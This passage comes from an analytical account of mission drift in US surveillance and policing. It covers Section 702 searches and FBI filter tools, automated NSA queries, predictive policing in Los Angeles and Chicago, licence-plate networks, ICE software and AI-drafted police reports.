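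The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. In January 2014 a majority of the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The law required records to be relevant to an investigation, and the majority thought that a record of every call was not relevant to any particular investigation. The law also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and did not provide for a daily supply of records that did not yet exist. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

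Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request those linked to a particular number or account. I would call the earlier programme drift even though judges had approved it, because an authorised change has to happen openly, and the judges had accepted the new meaning of "relevant" in secret opinions. The court could have stopped the programme but approved it for years, while the board could only publish its views. The board's report probably helped bring about the 2015 law, but the leak probably mattered more, since without it there would have been no public debate for the report to influence.

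### Collection from American companies under Section 702

In December 2005, journalists exposed the warrantless interception of messages. The government then asked the surveillance court to approve it. When the court resisted, officials turned to Congress and argued that technology had made the 1978 Act outdated. Foreigners' emails now often passed through American companies, so the Act could require a court order for a message between two people who had never been to the United States. Congress authorised the change through a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008, with an expiry date that required it to vote on the law again every few years.

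Under Section 702, the NSA targets foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad and expects to have foreign intelligence. It gives an American company an identifier, such as a target's email address, and the company must hand over all messages to and from that identifier. The NSA also scans traffic on the main internet cables into and out of the country for the same identifiers. No judge approves individual targets. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications that list the subjects of collection, along with rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans' information. The court approves or rejects the package.

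The programme has grown steadily, from 89,138 reported targets in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and earlier reports from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications in 2011, the last year with a public figure. Goitein estimates that the yearly total is now closer to a billion.

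### How Americans' messages became searchable

If a target in Karachi writes to a cousin in Chicago, the NSA collects both people's messages. The government calls this "incidental" collection, and it has turned down lawmakers' requests to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. Congress expected some incidental collection in 2008 and added two protections. It required the agencies to minimise what they kept and shared about Americans, and it barred them from targeting a foreigner in order to read a particular American's messages, a practice known as reverse targeting.

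These protections did not prevent searches for Americans in the messages the NSA had already collected. The NSA shares raw data with the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, and all four can generally keep it for at least five years. Their procedures let staff search it for a particular American's communications. Goitein calls this a "bait and switch", because the government promises the court that it is not targeting Americans and then looks them up in the results. Officials reply that an agency may use lawfully acquired information for any legitimate purpose. Goitein answers that Congress ordered the agencies to minimise Americans' information, which makes no sense if they may use it for anything. This seems a correct reading of "minimise", but Congress also told the agencies to allow for the use of evidence of crimes, so the 2008 law supports both sides.

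The clearest drift was at the FBI, which has a police mission as well as an intelligence one. Until 2024 its agents could search the data solely for evidence of an ordinary crime, which was scope drift because the NSA had collected the data as foreign intelligence. The oversight board found in 2023 that the FBI routinely searched for Americans at the earliest stages of its inquiries, before agents had facts to support a suspicion. Improper searches covered protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). Between 2018 and 2024 the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results in some criminal investigations, but Goitein says it never complied.

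Judges have disagreed about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for these searches. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a case in which a federal trial judge in New York held that some of them required one. The surveillance court instead judges whether the programme as a whole is reasonable, so it does not examine each search separately.

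### Counting the FBI's searches

For years the FBI resisted calls to disclose how often it searched for Americans. The first public figure came in 2022, after Congress and the court had forced the bureau to count the searches. The reported numbers have since fallen by more than 99%, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Year to November | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | All searches, with repeats, of systems that included Section 702 data |
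| 2022 | 204,090 | All searches, with repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Distinct search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Distinct search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Distinct search terms, without searches through a filter tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Distinct search terms, reportedly without searches through another filter tool |

A count of distinct terms includes an email address only once, however many times agents search for it. But one person can account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses. The FBI also runs batches of searches that share a justification. If one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. The figures therefore do not show how many people the FBI looked up.

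The fall in the FBI's Section 702 searches between 2021 and 2022 is the best evidence in this case that software, not policy, shaped what the FBI did. Before the change, agents who searched the FBI's systems got Section 702 data unless they opted out. Afterwards they had to opt in, and the total dropped from as many as 3.4 million to about 204,000. ODNI attributed about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches to a few large batches that looked for possible victims of foreign cyberattacks, but even without those, the total fell from about 1.5 million to 204,000. Other rules changed at around the same time, so the new default cannot explain the whole drop. But the law was the same, and most of the earlier searches seem to have reached foreign intelligence data because agents had not opted out.

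The 90% fall between 2023 and 2024 is harder to explain. In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act renewed Section 702 for two years. It required agents to write down a reason for each search for an American and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer first. It also required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days, and banned most searches made only for evidence of a crime. The court and the department's inspector general partly attributed the fall to these reforms. Goitein found it implausible that the reforms explained the whole fall, because the FBI had adopted most of the rules before the act passed.

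The FBI's 2025 figure was about a third higher than its 2024 figure, though ODNI described the increase as slight. About half of the terms, 3,934, concerned people whom the FBI was investigating, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, such as a possible victim of hacking. The other three agencies together reported 7,724 terms in 2025, up from 3,755 in 2023. Their total is now slightly higher than the FBI's, although the NSA's count includes approved terms that nobody has used.

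The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) reported reviews of 19,364 FBI searches, of which 171 (0.9%) broke the rule that a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. This was an improvement on the 4.2% error rate in an earlier set of reviews, but auditors could check only the searches that the FBI had recorded.

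### Drugs as foreign intelligence

The 2024 law also extended the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international production, distribution and financing of synthetic drugs, opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths. The NSA had done something similar in the early 1970s, when it listened for drug dealers on behalf of a police agency, but no statute authorized that work. After the 2024 law, the government asked the court for a separate counternarcotics certification.

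The court refused on 20 February 2025 out of concern for Americans, though it accepted that fighting the drug trade was a compelling interest and did not object to the proposed targets. Under FISA, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to the country's ability to protect itself against a threat, but information about an American counts only if it is necessary for that purpose. If the NSA targets a shipping clerk in Mexico who books lorries for a cartel, and he writes to his sister in Texas about his work, her replies may well relate to the drug trade but would rarely be necessary to protect the country against it.

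The judge noted that the new certification could reach "more minor actors" in the trade, so it was likely to bring in many messages like the sister's. The proposed rules did not spell out the stricter test. The government said its staff knew the test well, but the court wanted it in writing, with practical guidance. The court also wanted to keep the programme from becoming a tool of ordinary crime control, so it proposed a higher bar for passing evidence of any American's drug crime to the police. The government amended its rules, and the court approved them on 9 April. Only the CIA and the NSA may use raw data collected under the new certification.

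This change was authorised, and the court did the job Congress had given it, but the executive had a large say in how far the change went. It read the new definition broadly, requiring only that information bear on the country's ability to counter the drug trade, and the court largely deferred to that reading. In March 2025 the judge said the reading was broader than had been apparent the previous September, when the court approved other certifications that used the same definition.

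The law also greatly widened the range of businesses that must help with collection, and it allowed the NSA to search the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, even when there is no suspicion against them. Critics dislike both changes. The court upheld the vetting rules, according to ODNI.

### Filter tools

While Congress was tightening the rules for searches, the FBI had a tool that let agents search without following them. The court called the tool an "advanced filter function", and the government blacked out the name of the system it belonged to.

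Suppose an agent looks up a foreign target and gets 4,000 messages. The tool lists everyone who has corresponded with the target and how many times each person appears. The agent picks a man in Ohio from the list and sees the 12 messages that he and the target exchanged. The FBI did not require a written reason or advance approval for this, count it as a search or submit it for audit, although it would have done all of these if the agent had typed the man's email address into the search box.

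The counting rules covered only queries, and the FBI did not count these searches because it did not treat a choice from the menu as a query. It apparently regarded the tool as a way to sort results that an agent already had. In August 2024 overseers at the Justice Department learned of the tool and began to examine it. They concluded that each choice launched a new search of the raw data, with the chosen person's account as the search term. The department told the court in February 2025 that it had no access to the historical records it needed to check whether past searches had complied with the rules. The FBI turned the tool off and promised to notify the court before using it again.

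The tool resulted in scope drift because it let agents turn a search for a foreigner into an inquiry about an American without the safeguards that Congress had just written into law. The approval rules exist for cases where an agent's interest shifts in this way. The FBI's view has some merit, since an agent who may read all 4,000 messages would see the 12 from Ohio anyway, and reading only those 12 exposes fewer people. Nobody has shown that the FBI built the tool to evade the rules.

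It is unclear how many searches went uncounted. Goitein suggested that the tool might help explain why the reported figure fell so far in 2024. The count rose by only about 1,900 after the FBI turned the tool off in early 2025, which suggests that agents had not been using it for most of their searches. But the FBI reportedly had another filter tool in use by then, which weakens this evidence.

The second tool came to light through the court's annual ruling of 17 March 2026, which is classified and known to the public only through the press. The judge approved the programme for another year but objected to filter tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The New York Times reported that the agencies would have to redesign the tools. In the court's view, an analyst who narrows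 the results to one American's messages has in effect searched for that American. The Brennan Center says the Justice Department seems to have approved the second tool, which would mean that its lawyers had not learned the broader lesson from the first.

The government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem, and it was appealing, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Unclassified talking points described the matter as one of "discreet technical capabilities" that "could present deficiencies".

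### Automated searches and AI

Little is public about how the agencies use AI to search and summarise intercepts. One of the earliest known uses is speech recognition. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on documents Snowden had leaked, that the NSA could automatically turn phone calls into rough transcripts for analysts to search.

The March 2025 opinion describes a more recent automated system at the NSA, though the government redacted the system's name and most of the details. The system can automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers that the NSA is already tracking under Executive Order 12333, which governs much of its collection abroad. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, and nobody was confirming that these searches met the FISA standard.

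In September 2024 the court told the government to say whether it could suspend the automated searches. The government replied that doing so would "significantly degrade NSA's ability to produce a complete SIGINT [signals intelligence] product". In December the government declared the searches lawful, on the grounds that internal policies kept the NSA within the FISA definition in practice. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported this and asked for more. The NSA had come to depend on the system before anyone had established that its searches were lawful, and the government then used that dependence as an argument for keeping it.

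Systems built on large language models would be harder still to fit into the counting rules. If an analyst asked one to summarise a foreign professor's correspondence over the past year and describe the views of everyone who wrote to the professor, the request would name no American, but the answer might include a paragraph on each of six Americans. This would count as no searches for an American under a rule that counts search terms, but as six under a rule based on what comes back, which is closer to the court's reported reasoning in March 2026. Because such a system could read everything, it would also remove the limit set by analysts' time. In the 1960s, by one NSA official's account, analysts were too busy to look at Americans' telegrams.

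### The agencies' case for Section 702

The government says more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the main intelligence summary for the White House, relies on Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). According to an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the programme supplies 77% of the FBI's technical reporting on Russia, 77% on Iran, 53% on China and 95% on cyber threats. The oversight board, which had found little value in the telephone records, concluded in July 2014 that Section 702 had been valuable. Even Goitein accepts that the law has served its purpose against foreign threats, and says there would be little to debate if the government used it only for that.

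These figures support collection on foreigners, but Congress is mainly divided over searches for Americans, which the agencies defend with fewer figures. ODNI says that a search collects no new data and can clear someone, for example by showing that a traveller shares a name with a terrorist. Searches can also identify the victims of a foreign hacking campaign so that the FBI can warn them. Officials say that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. It would stop them from following hunches, but critics want it for that reason, because warrants are meant to prevent officials from searching people's private messages on a hunch. The argument about warning victims is stronger, and Congress could address it with an exception to the warrant requirement.

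### The lapse of 2026

The 2024 law ran until April 2026. The administration asked for an 18-month extension without changes, while members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement. A late-night stand-off ended in an extension of only ten days, according to Guariglia (2026) in *Keep Pushing*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Congress later moved the date to 12 June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead ODNI temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Attempts at another temporary extension failed amid opposition from both parties, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Section 702 then expired.

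Collection continued because existing orders legally stay in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply and that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The March ruling therefore keeps the programme going until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target under the stricter test of the 1978 Act, which few agencies could manage for 350,000 targets. The expiry also repealed Sections 703 and 704, which had required court orders to target Americans abroad, so some of the protection Americans had gained since 1978 disappeared along with the power critics wanted to limit.

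The law's expiry date gives Congress a regular chance to change it, but members have had to decide without much of the relevant evidence. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the government to publish the March opinion within 15 days, but it was still secret in December. The 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing significant opinions for release, which passed in mid-September if the opinion is as significant as press reports suggest. In March a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to disclose records of Section 702 violations, and the department was still withholding them a month later, according to *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026).

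In November the heads of ODNI, the CIA and the Justice Department warned Congress in a joint letter that delaying renewal of Section 702 would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Supporters hoped to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before the Democrats took control of both houses in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted it done by then because he expected the new Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Warner also favoured renewal, but Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

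On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress not to add the law to the defence bill without a proper debate and vote. Six days later negotiators had still not decided whether to include it. Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley had already asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap left by the lapse. Such an order would return at least some of the surveillance to the president's sole authority, as it was before 1978.

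## Police prediction, shared databases and AI since 2008

While the FBI was searching foreign intelligence for information about Americans, American police forces were borrowing methods from intelligence agencies. Police traditionally start with a crime and look for the person responsible, while intelligence staff start with people or patterns that worry them and try to act before anything happens. CompStat had already pushed commanders towards prevention, but its maps showed past crimes. From about 2008, police forces began to acquire forecasts of where the next crime would occur and who would be involved, along with databases that included people not suspected of anything.

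William Bratton, who had introduced CompStat in New York, worked with federal officials on predictive policing while he was chief of the Los Angeles Police Department. According to *What Works in American Policing*, a survey by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, the National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies in 2009 to develop predictive models. Forecasts about places mostly changed patrol routes, while forecasts about people changed whom officers watched, visited and suspected.

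### Forecasting places

The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration between the LAPD and UCLA. Its designers borrowed an earthquake model in which each shock temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Burglars and car thieves often return to a street where they have succeeded, so one crime raises the short-term risk of another there.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the method. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and gives each one a daily score:

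score = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω*e*^(−ω*t*)

Here μ is the box's long-run rate of crime, *t* is the number of days since a given crime, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. Box A, on a busy shopping street, has a long-run rate of 0.05 crimes a day and has had none lately, so it scores 0.05. Box B, on a quiet street, has a rate of 0.01, but thieves broke into cars there yesterday and three days ago. Those crimes add 0.027 and 0.022, for a total of 0.059, so officers should go to Box B. If nothing more happens there for a week, its score falls to about 0.035 and Box A overtakes it.

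Each night the software re-estimated the model from the past year's crime reports and picked the top 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift in a police division. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer. To test the software in three Los Angeles divisions, Mohler and colleagues randomly gave officers either its boxes or a crime analyst's each day. The maps looked identical, so officers did not know which they had. In separate accuracy tests, the software predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols that used the software's boxes cut crime by an average of 7.4%. Patrols that used the analysts' boxes had less than half that effect, and it was not statistically significant.

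The trial's design was strong, but the R Street Institute points out that several of the people who ran it had a financial stake in PredPol. An independent randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. A 2024 review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found six that met the strongest standard of evidence.

Critics mostly object to the data. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the writer Haskins's observation that seismographs are everywhere, so they record earthquakes wherever they strike. Police record a crime only if a victim reports it or an officer finds it. If the software sends officers to a neighbourhood and they find more offences there, those offences raise the neighbourhood's score, and the software sends officers back. In one simulation, researchers fed Oakland's drug arrests into a similar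 algorithm, and it concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods where police had already made most of their arrests.

The objection is strong for drug offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them. It is weaker for the LAPD's actual use of PredPol, which covered vehicle theft and theft from vehicles, because owners usually report those crimes. Reports are also biased, though, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which examines uses such as West Midlands Police's knife-crime model, advises care with them. It also warns that extra patrols in a hotspot can increase stop and search there, even if the force does not intend it.

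PredPol changed the LAPD's mission very little. The aim was to deter car crime both before and after the software arrived. Many officers largely ignored the software, and "I already know where the crime's at" was a typical response.

### The Chicago list

Chicago's Strategic Subject List started from a finding that people who had been arrested alongside someone who was later murdered were at much higher risk of being murdered themselves. In theory, police could find these people and help them before anyone shot them.

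The Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version, which considered only how many murder victims had been arrested with a person and how many others had been arrested with one of that person's fellow arrestees. The model gave recent links more weight, and each additional link raised its risk estimate by more than the last. For some people it produced odds thousands of times those of the general public. The developers did not trust these figures, so they capped them at "500+". Police staff then reviewed the results, and in March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people.

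Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They compared people on the list with unlisted people who had similar scores, ages and arrest records. Over the following year, the listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. City-wide homicides fell, but they had begun to fall before the list appeared.

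The figure of 2.88 is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group, and the two groups still differed a little in risk, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The explanation for it came from officers, who told Saunders and colleagues that when a shooting happened, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Listed people also had more contact with police, but this did not account for the arrests.

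Almost nobody on the list had been offered help. Headquarters held commanders responsible for the people on their lists but, beyond recommending the department's existing anti-gang programmes, did not tell them what to do. Most commanders told officers to visit listed people at home or approach them when they came across them. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal scheme, in which the commander and a charity worker visited people to warn them that they were in danger. At the CompStat meetings that the RAND team watched, two-thirds of commanders' presentations did not mention the list. When senior officers did give advice, they suggested, among other things, that officers stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer.

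The forecast made this easier because it did not separate likely victims from likely killers. Commanders had one list for both, although a person who needs protection from a gang and a person who is about to shoot someone call for opposite responses. The list came without instructions, and a police force has far more officers who can arrest people than officers who can find them a job or a flat, so it unsurprisingly became a list of suspects. This was scope drift, though enforcement was never entirely absent from the plan. The Chicago Police Department describes its later home visits as both a warning about the consequences of crime and an introduction to social services.

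By July 2018 the list had grown to include scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The newer versions forecast whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months, from facts such as age at latest arrest, past shootings and arrests for weapons or violence. The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offence. It did not score shooting victims it had never arrested, because its records gave them no identification number. This was a serious defect in a tool meant to find people at risk of being shot, and it suggests how far the purpose had moved towards offenders.

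The scores helped the department choose people for the home visits, but they could also count towards selection for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, and they were a technical component of the city's gang strategy. From March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports. Anyone who had received a home visit could face harsher charges at the next arrest, even if no court had convicted them. Several senior officers told the inspectors that the scores were only for the home visits, although the department's directives listed the other uses. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's records identified 16.3% as gang members.

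Staff also told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the department shared them with the county sheriff and sometimes sent them to the mayor's office and to prosecutors. Nobody monitored how those offices used them. The scores were out of date because the department did not recalculate them between August 2016 and January 2019.

RAND's findings had little effect on the programme. When its study of the first version came out in 2016, the department replied that it was already using the fifth, and neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions two to five. The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, and the inspector general published the advisory in January 2020. The R Street Institute credits the inspector general with the closure, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General does not make that claim. The office records that federal funding ended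 in September 2019, and that the department had no plan to continue without it and did not have a copy of the model. Inspectors were asking questions before the programme closed, which may also have contributed.

### Points in Los Angeles

The LAPD did not at first promise help as part of its person-based programme, Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration). The programme's designers compared it to surgery that removes tumours. It began in one division in 2011 and reached 16 of the city's 21 by 2018. Analysts gave people points, and each division kept a list of at least 12 "chronic offenders" with the highest totals.

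A person received five points each for gang membership, for being on parole or probation, for a past arrest with a handgun and for a violent crime on record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017), which draws on the sociologist Sarah Brayne's two and a half years studying the department, quotes an officer who said that every contact added a point, even a stop for jaywalking. On that account, a gang member on probation whom officers had stopped ten times would have 20 points, while someone on parole with a handgun arrest and a violent crime, but no recent stops, would have 15. High scores led officers to stop people, and each stop raised the score. The department told its inspector general that only contacts involving a gun counted, but no document defined "quality police contact".

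The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that practice varied widely between divisions. Some ignored the points and took names from detectives, and 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points. Three divisions listed people who had only been arrested for property crimes, although the programme was meant for gun violence. Of the people with detailed scores, 44% had one violent arrest or none. Being listed led to little police contact for most people. Officers could not find the person in about 70% of the visits they recorded.

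The review also described how the programme's goal had changed. The original materials aimed to remove violent people from a neighbourhood, presumably by arresting them. Later documents aimed to deter them with letters and visits, and some divisions seemed to use the list only to keep track of people. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General noted that these goals need different measures of success. An arrest counts as a success if the goal is removal, but as a failure if the goal is deterrence. Because nobody had chosen between the goals, it was impossible to tell whether the programme worked.

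The research firm that helped design LASER credited it with cutting homicides in the first division from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The inspector general compared targeted zones with the rest of each division from 2017 to 2018 and found better results in the zones in seven divisions, and the same or worse in six. The inspector general also reported that the count of police hours in the zones was inflated, because three zones each included a police building and the system counted the hours that patrol cars were parked there. Those hours made up as much as a third of the city-wide total.

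Outside pressure worked faster in Los Angeles than in Chicago. Civil liberties groups took their concerns to the civilian Board of Police Commissioners in July 2018. The board ordered the review in August, and the department suspended the chronic offender database that month, before the inspectors reported. After the review appeared, in March 2019, the department said it would stop collecting information on the people it thought most likely to commit crimes, Courthouse News Service reported. The department kept using PredPol for another year. It ended the program in an April 2020 memorandum because of the pandemic's effect on the city's budget, and said that activists' concerns were not the reason, according to BuzzFeed News.

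In Pasco County, Florida, where no comparable body stepped in, a similar programme did much more harm. From 2011 the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies described orders to pressure people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run such a programme again.

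### What changed inside the LAPD

Brayne interviewed and observed 75 people, mostly in the LAPD. Because some divisions adopted the new systems during her fieldwork while others had not yet, she could compare officers with and without the tools in the same department, under the same chief and politics. Few studies of drift can make this comparison.

She concluded that the point system and the PredPol boxes mostly put numbers on what officers already did. Larger changes came from the department's databases, above all from a platform made by Palantir, a company that first built software for national defence with some funding from the CIA's investment arm. Officers had previously looked up criminal records, number plates and traffic tickets in separate systems, and Palantir put them on one screen. Officers could also set it to alert them whenever a named person, car or address turned up in new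 data, where previously they had to search for it themselves.

The platform also included people with no police record. An officer who clicked on a suspect saw a web of relatives, lovers, colleagues, addresses and phones, and could ask for an alert if any of those people came into contact with the police. The department had data on repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and road tolls, and staff talked of adding hospital cameras and the phone numbers that customers gave to pizza chains. One detective could see how many times other officers had looked up a name in a national system. He told Brayne that "just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," and took a high count as a sign of guilt.

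She concludes that police were moving from answering crime to collecting data on possible offenders, though patrol officers still spent most of their day on calls. An officer who followed people with high LASER scores explained that stops let police learn "who is out on the street", whether or not those people were committing a crime. Collecting that information is an intelligence aim that no legislature had given the LAPD.

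Software was only one cause. Brayne notes that the Supreme Court had already made it easier to stop people on a pretext, and that federal money for local intelligence work grew after the attacks of 2001. A settlement with the Justice Department over police abuses required the LAPD to build a data system to monitor its own officers, which encouraged the use of data elsewhere. California had also made local agencies in Los Angeles County responsible for about 500 more released prisoners each month, and the agencies needed a way to decide whom to watch. Suppliers created some of the demand. At trade conferences, Brayne saw salespeople show police a military use of the software and ask if they would like something similar. This was more common than what she had expected, which was police describing a problem and asking for a tool. A civilian LAPD employee complained about the same habit of starting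 with the tool, saying "We just never think about to what end."

The police had good arguments for the systems. Budgets were tight, and a supervisor said that people overreact to a cluster of three or four crimes that may be chance. Police also solved cases with the databases. After three thefts of copper wire, officers searched the system for cars that had been near all three places at the right times, and found the thieves' car. In another case, someone left a body at a remote spot near a licence-plate reader, which had recorded three cars in the relevant period, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton. Detectives guessed that the Compton car was involved, found that its owner belonged to a gang at war with the victim's, and got a search warrant.

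Defenders also point to focused deterrence, in which police warn a small number of high-risk people and offer them services and community support. Most evaluations have found that it reduces violence, sometimes by a lot. Chicago said it was doing something similar. The choice of people seems to matter less than whether they get real help and know why they were chosen.

Officers were less keen on data about themselves. LAPD cars had devices that could report their position every five seconds, but the department kept the devices switched off during part of Brayne's fieldwork because the police union objected.

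### Fusion centres and licence-plate readers

Much of this data passes between agencies through fusion centres, offices where local, state and federal staff pool information. After the attacks of 2001, the United States set up 78 of them with federal money to help prevent further attacks. Terrorism is rare, and a centre in a mid-sized state might go years without a real case. Most expanded to cover "all crimes", and many added natural disasters.

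In 2012 a Senate subcommittee on investigations found that the centres' reports to the Department of Homeland Security had not helped to disrupt any active terrorist plot, that many had nothing to do with terrorism, and that some may have infringed Americans' civil liberties. More than a third of the centres' mission statements it reviewed did not mention terrorism. The department disputed the findings and argued that the subcommittee had ignored the centres' other work. That reply is partly fair, because federal guidance had encouraged the "all crimes" approach and so had at least partly authorised the change. But Congress had paid for the centres as a defence against terrorism and had not openly voted on anything else. The centres' staff also had a practical reason to welcome the change, since robberies and drug cases gave them work to do.

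Police first justified licence-plate readers, cameras that photograph every passing car and record the time and place, as a way to spot stolen cars and people with outstanding warrants. Police can do this by checking each plate against a list, without storing records of anyone else. By the time of Brayne's fieldwork, the LAPD most often used the readers to store records of every car in case a future investigation needed them. An analyst showed her how the records revealed where a person of interest usually parked at night.

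Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017, linked the cameras of thousands of police forces, so that an officer in one state could search those in another. In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records that came out later showed that deputies had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and towns had bought them to catch car thieves.

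### Immigration agents and local data

The news outlet 404 Media reported the same month that local and state police had run more than 4,000 Flock searches for federal agencies or for reasons that appeared to concern immigration. The immigration agency ICE had no contract with Flock, so its agents asked local officers to run searches for them. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had also given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras, although a state law forbids the use of that data for immigration enforcement. Flock said it had been running a small federal trial, and paused it.

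The timing was political, because the cameras had been in place for years before the Trump administration sought many more deportations. The network meant that a federal agent looking for a car needed only one willing officer anywhere. Otherwise the agent would have had to persuade one police force after another, and forces in states such as Illinois would have had to refuse. Deportation was always ICE's job, so the mission drift happened in the local forces, whose cameras came to serve a purpose that some of their state legislatures had expressly ruled out.

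ICE has also adopted AI tools. In April 2025 it agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose people for deportation and track them until they leave. That summer reporters disclosed Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents scan someone's face with a phone and search for a match in government photographs, many of them taken to check travellers' identities at airports and borders. In January 2026, 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each and a score for how likely the person's address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the health department, which runs Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

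Unlike Chicago's score, ELITE's estimates whether a person will be at home. It does not measure whether that person is dangerous. If agents choose neighbourhoods by the number of likely addresses on the map, they will go first to the people who are easiest to find, whatever priorities the agency has announced. That would be goal displacement, but too little is public about how agents use the map to know whether it is happening.

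### Reports that software writes

Police officers spend much of their time on reports. In April 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, began selling Draft One, software that transcribes body camera audio and uses a large language model to write a narrative of the incident from the transcript. The draft leaves gaps for details that the officer must fill in before editing and signing it.

Before Draft One, officers wrote reports from memory, and lawyers could test them against the video. With Draft One the officer starts from a text based on the recording, so the report and the recording are no longer independent. Because the draft is made from sound, it leaves out anything nobody spoke about, such as a hand moving towards a pocket. It also includes what the officer said aloud, so "stop resisting" may go into the account whether or not anyone was resisting. Prosecutors use the report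 to decide on charges, and a judge may see little else at a bail hearing. Officers can correct the draft, but someone who reads a fluent account at the end of a long shift may come to remember the event as the draft describes it.

The report-drafting software was sold mainly as a way to save time, but independent evidence that it does so is weak. A randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in 2024, found that officers with the software finished their reports no faster than officers without it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and also found no significant saving, because officers spent the time checking the drafts. Some forces that work with Axon have reported large savings. The models have improved since these trials, so newer versions may do better, though faster drafting does not reduce the time needed to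 check a report carefully.

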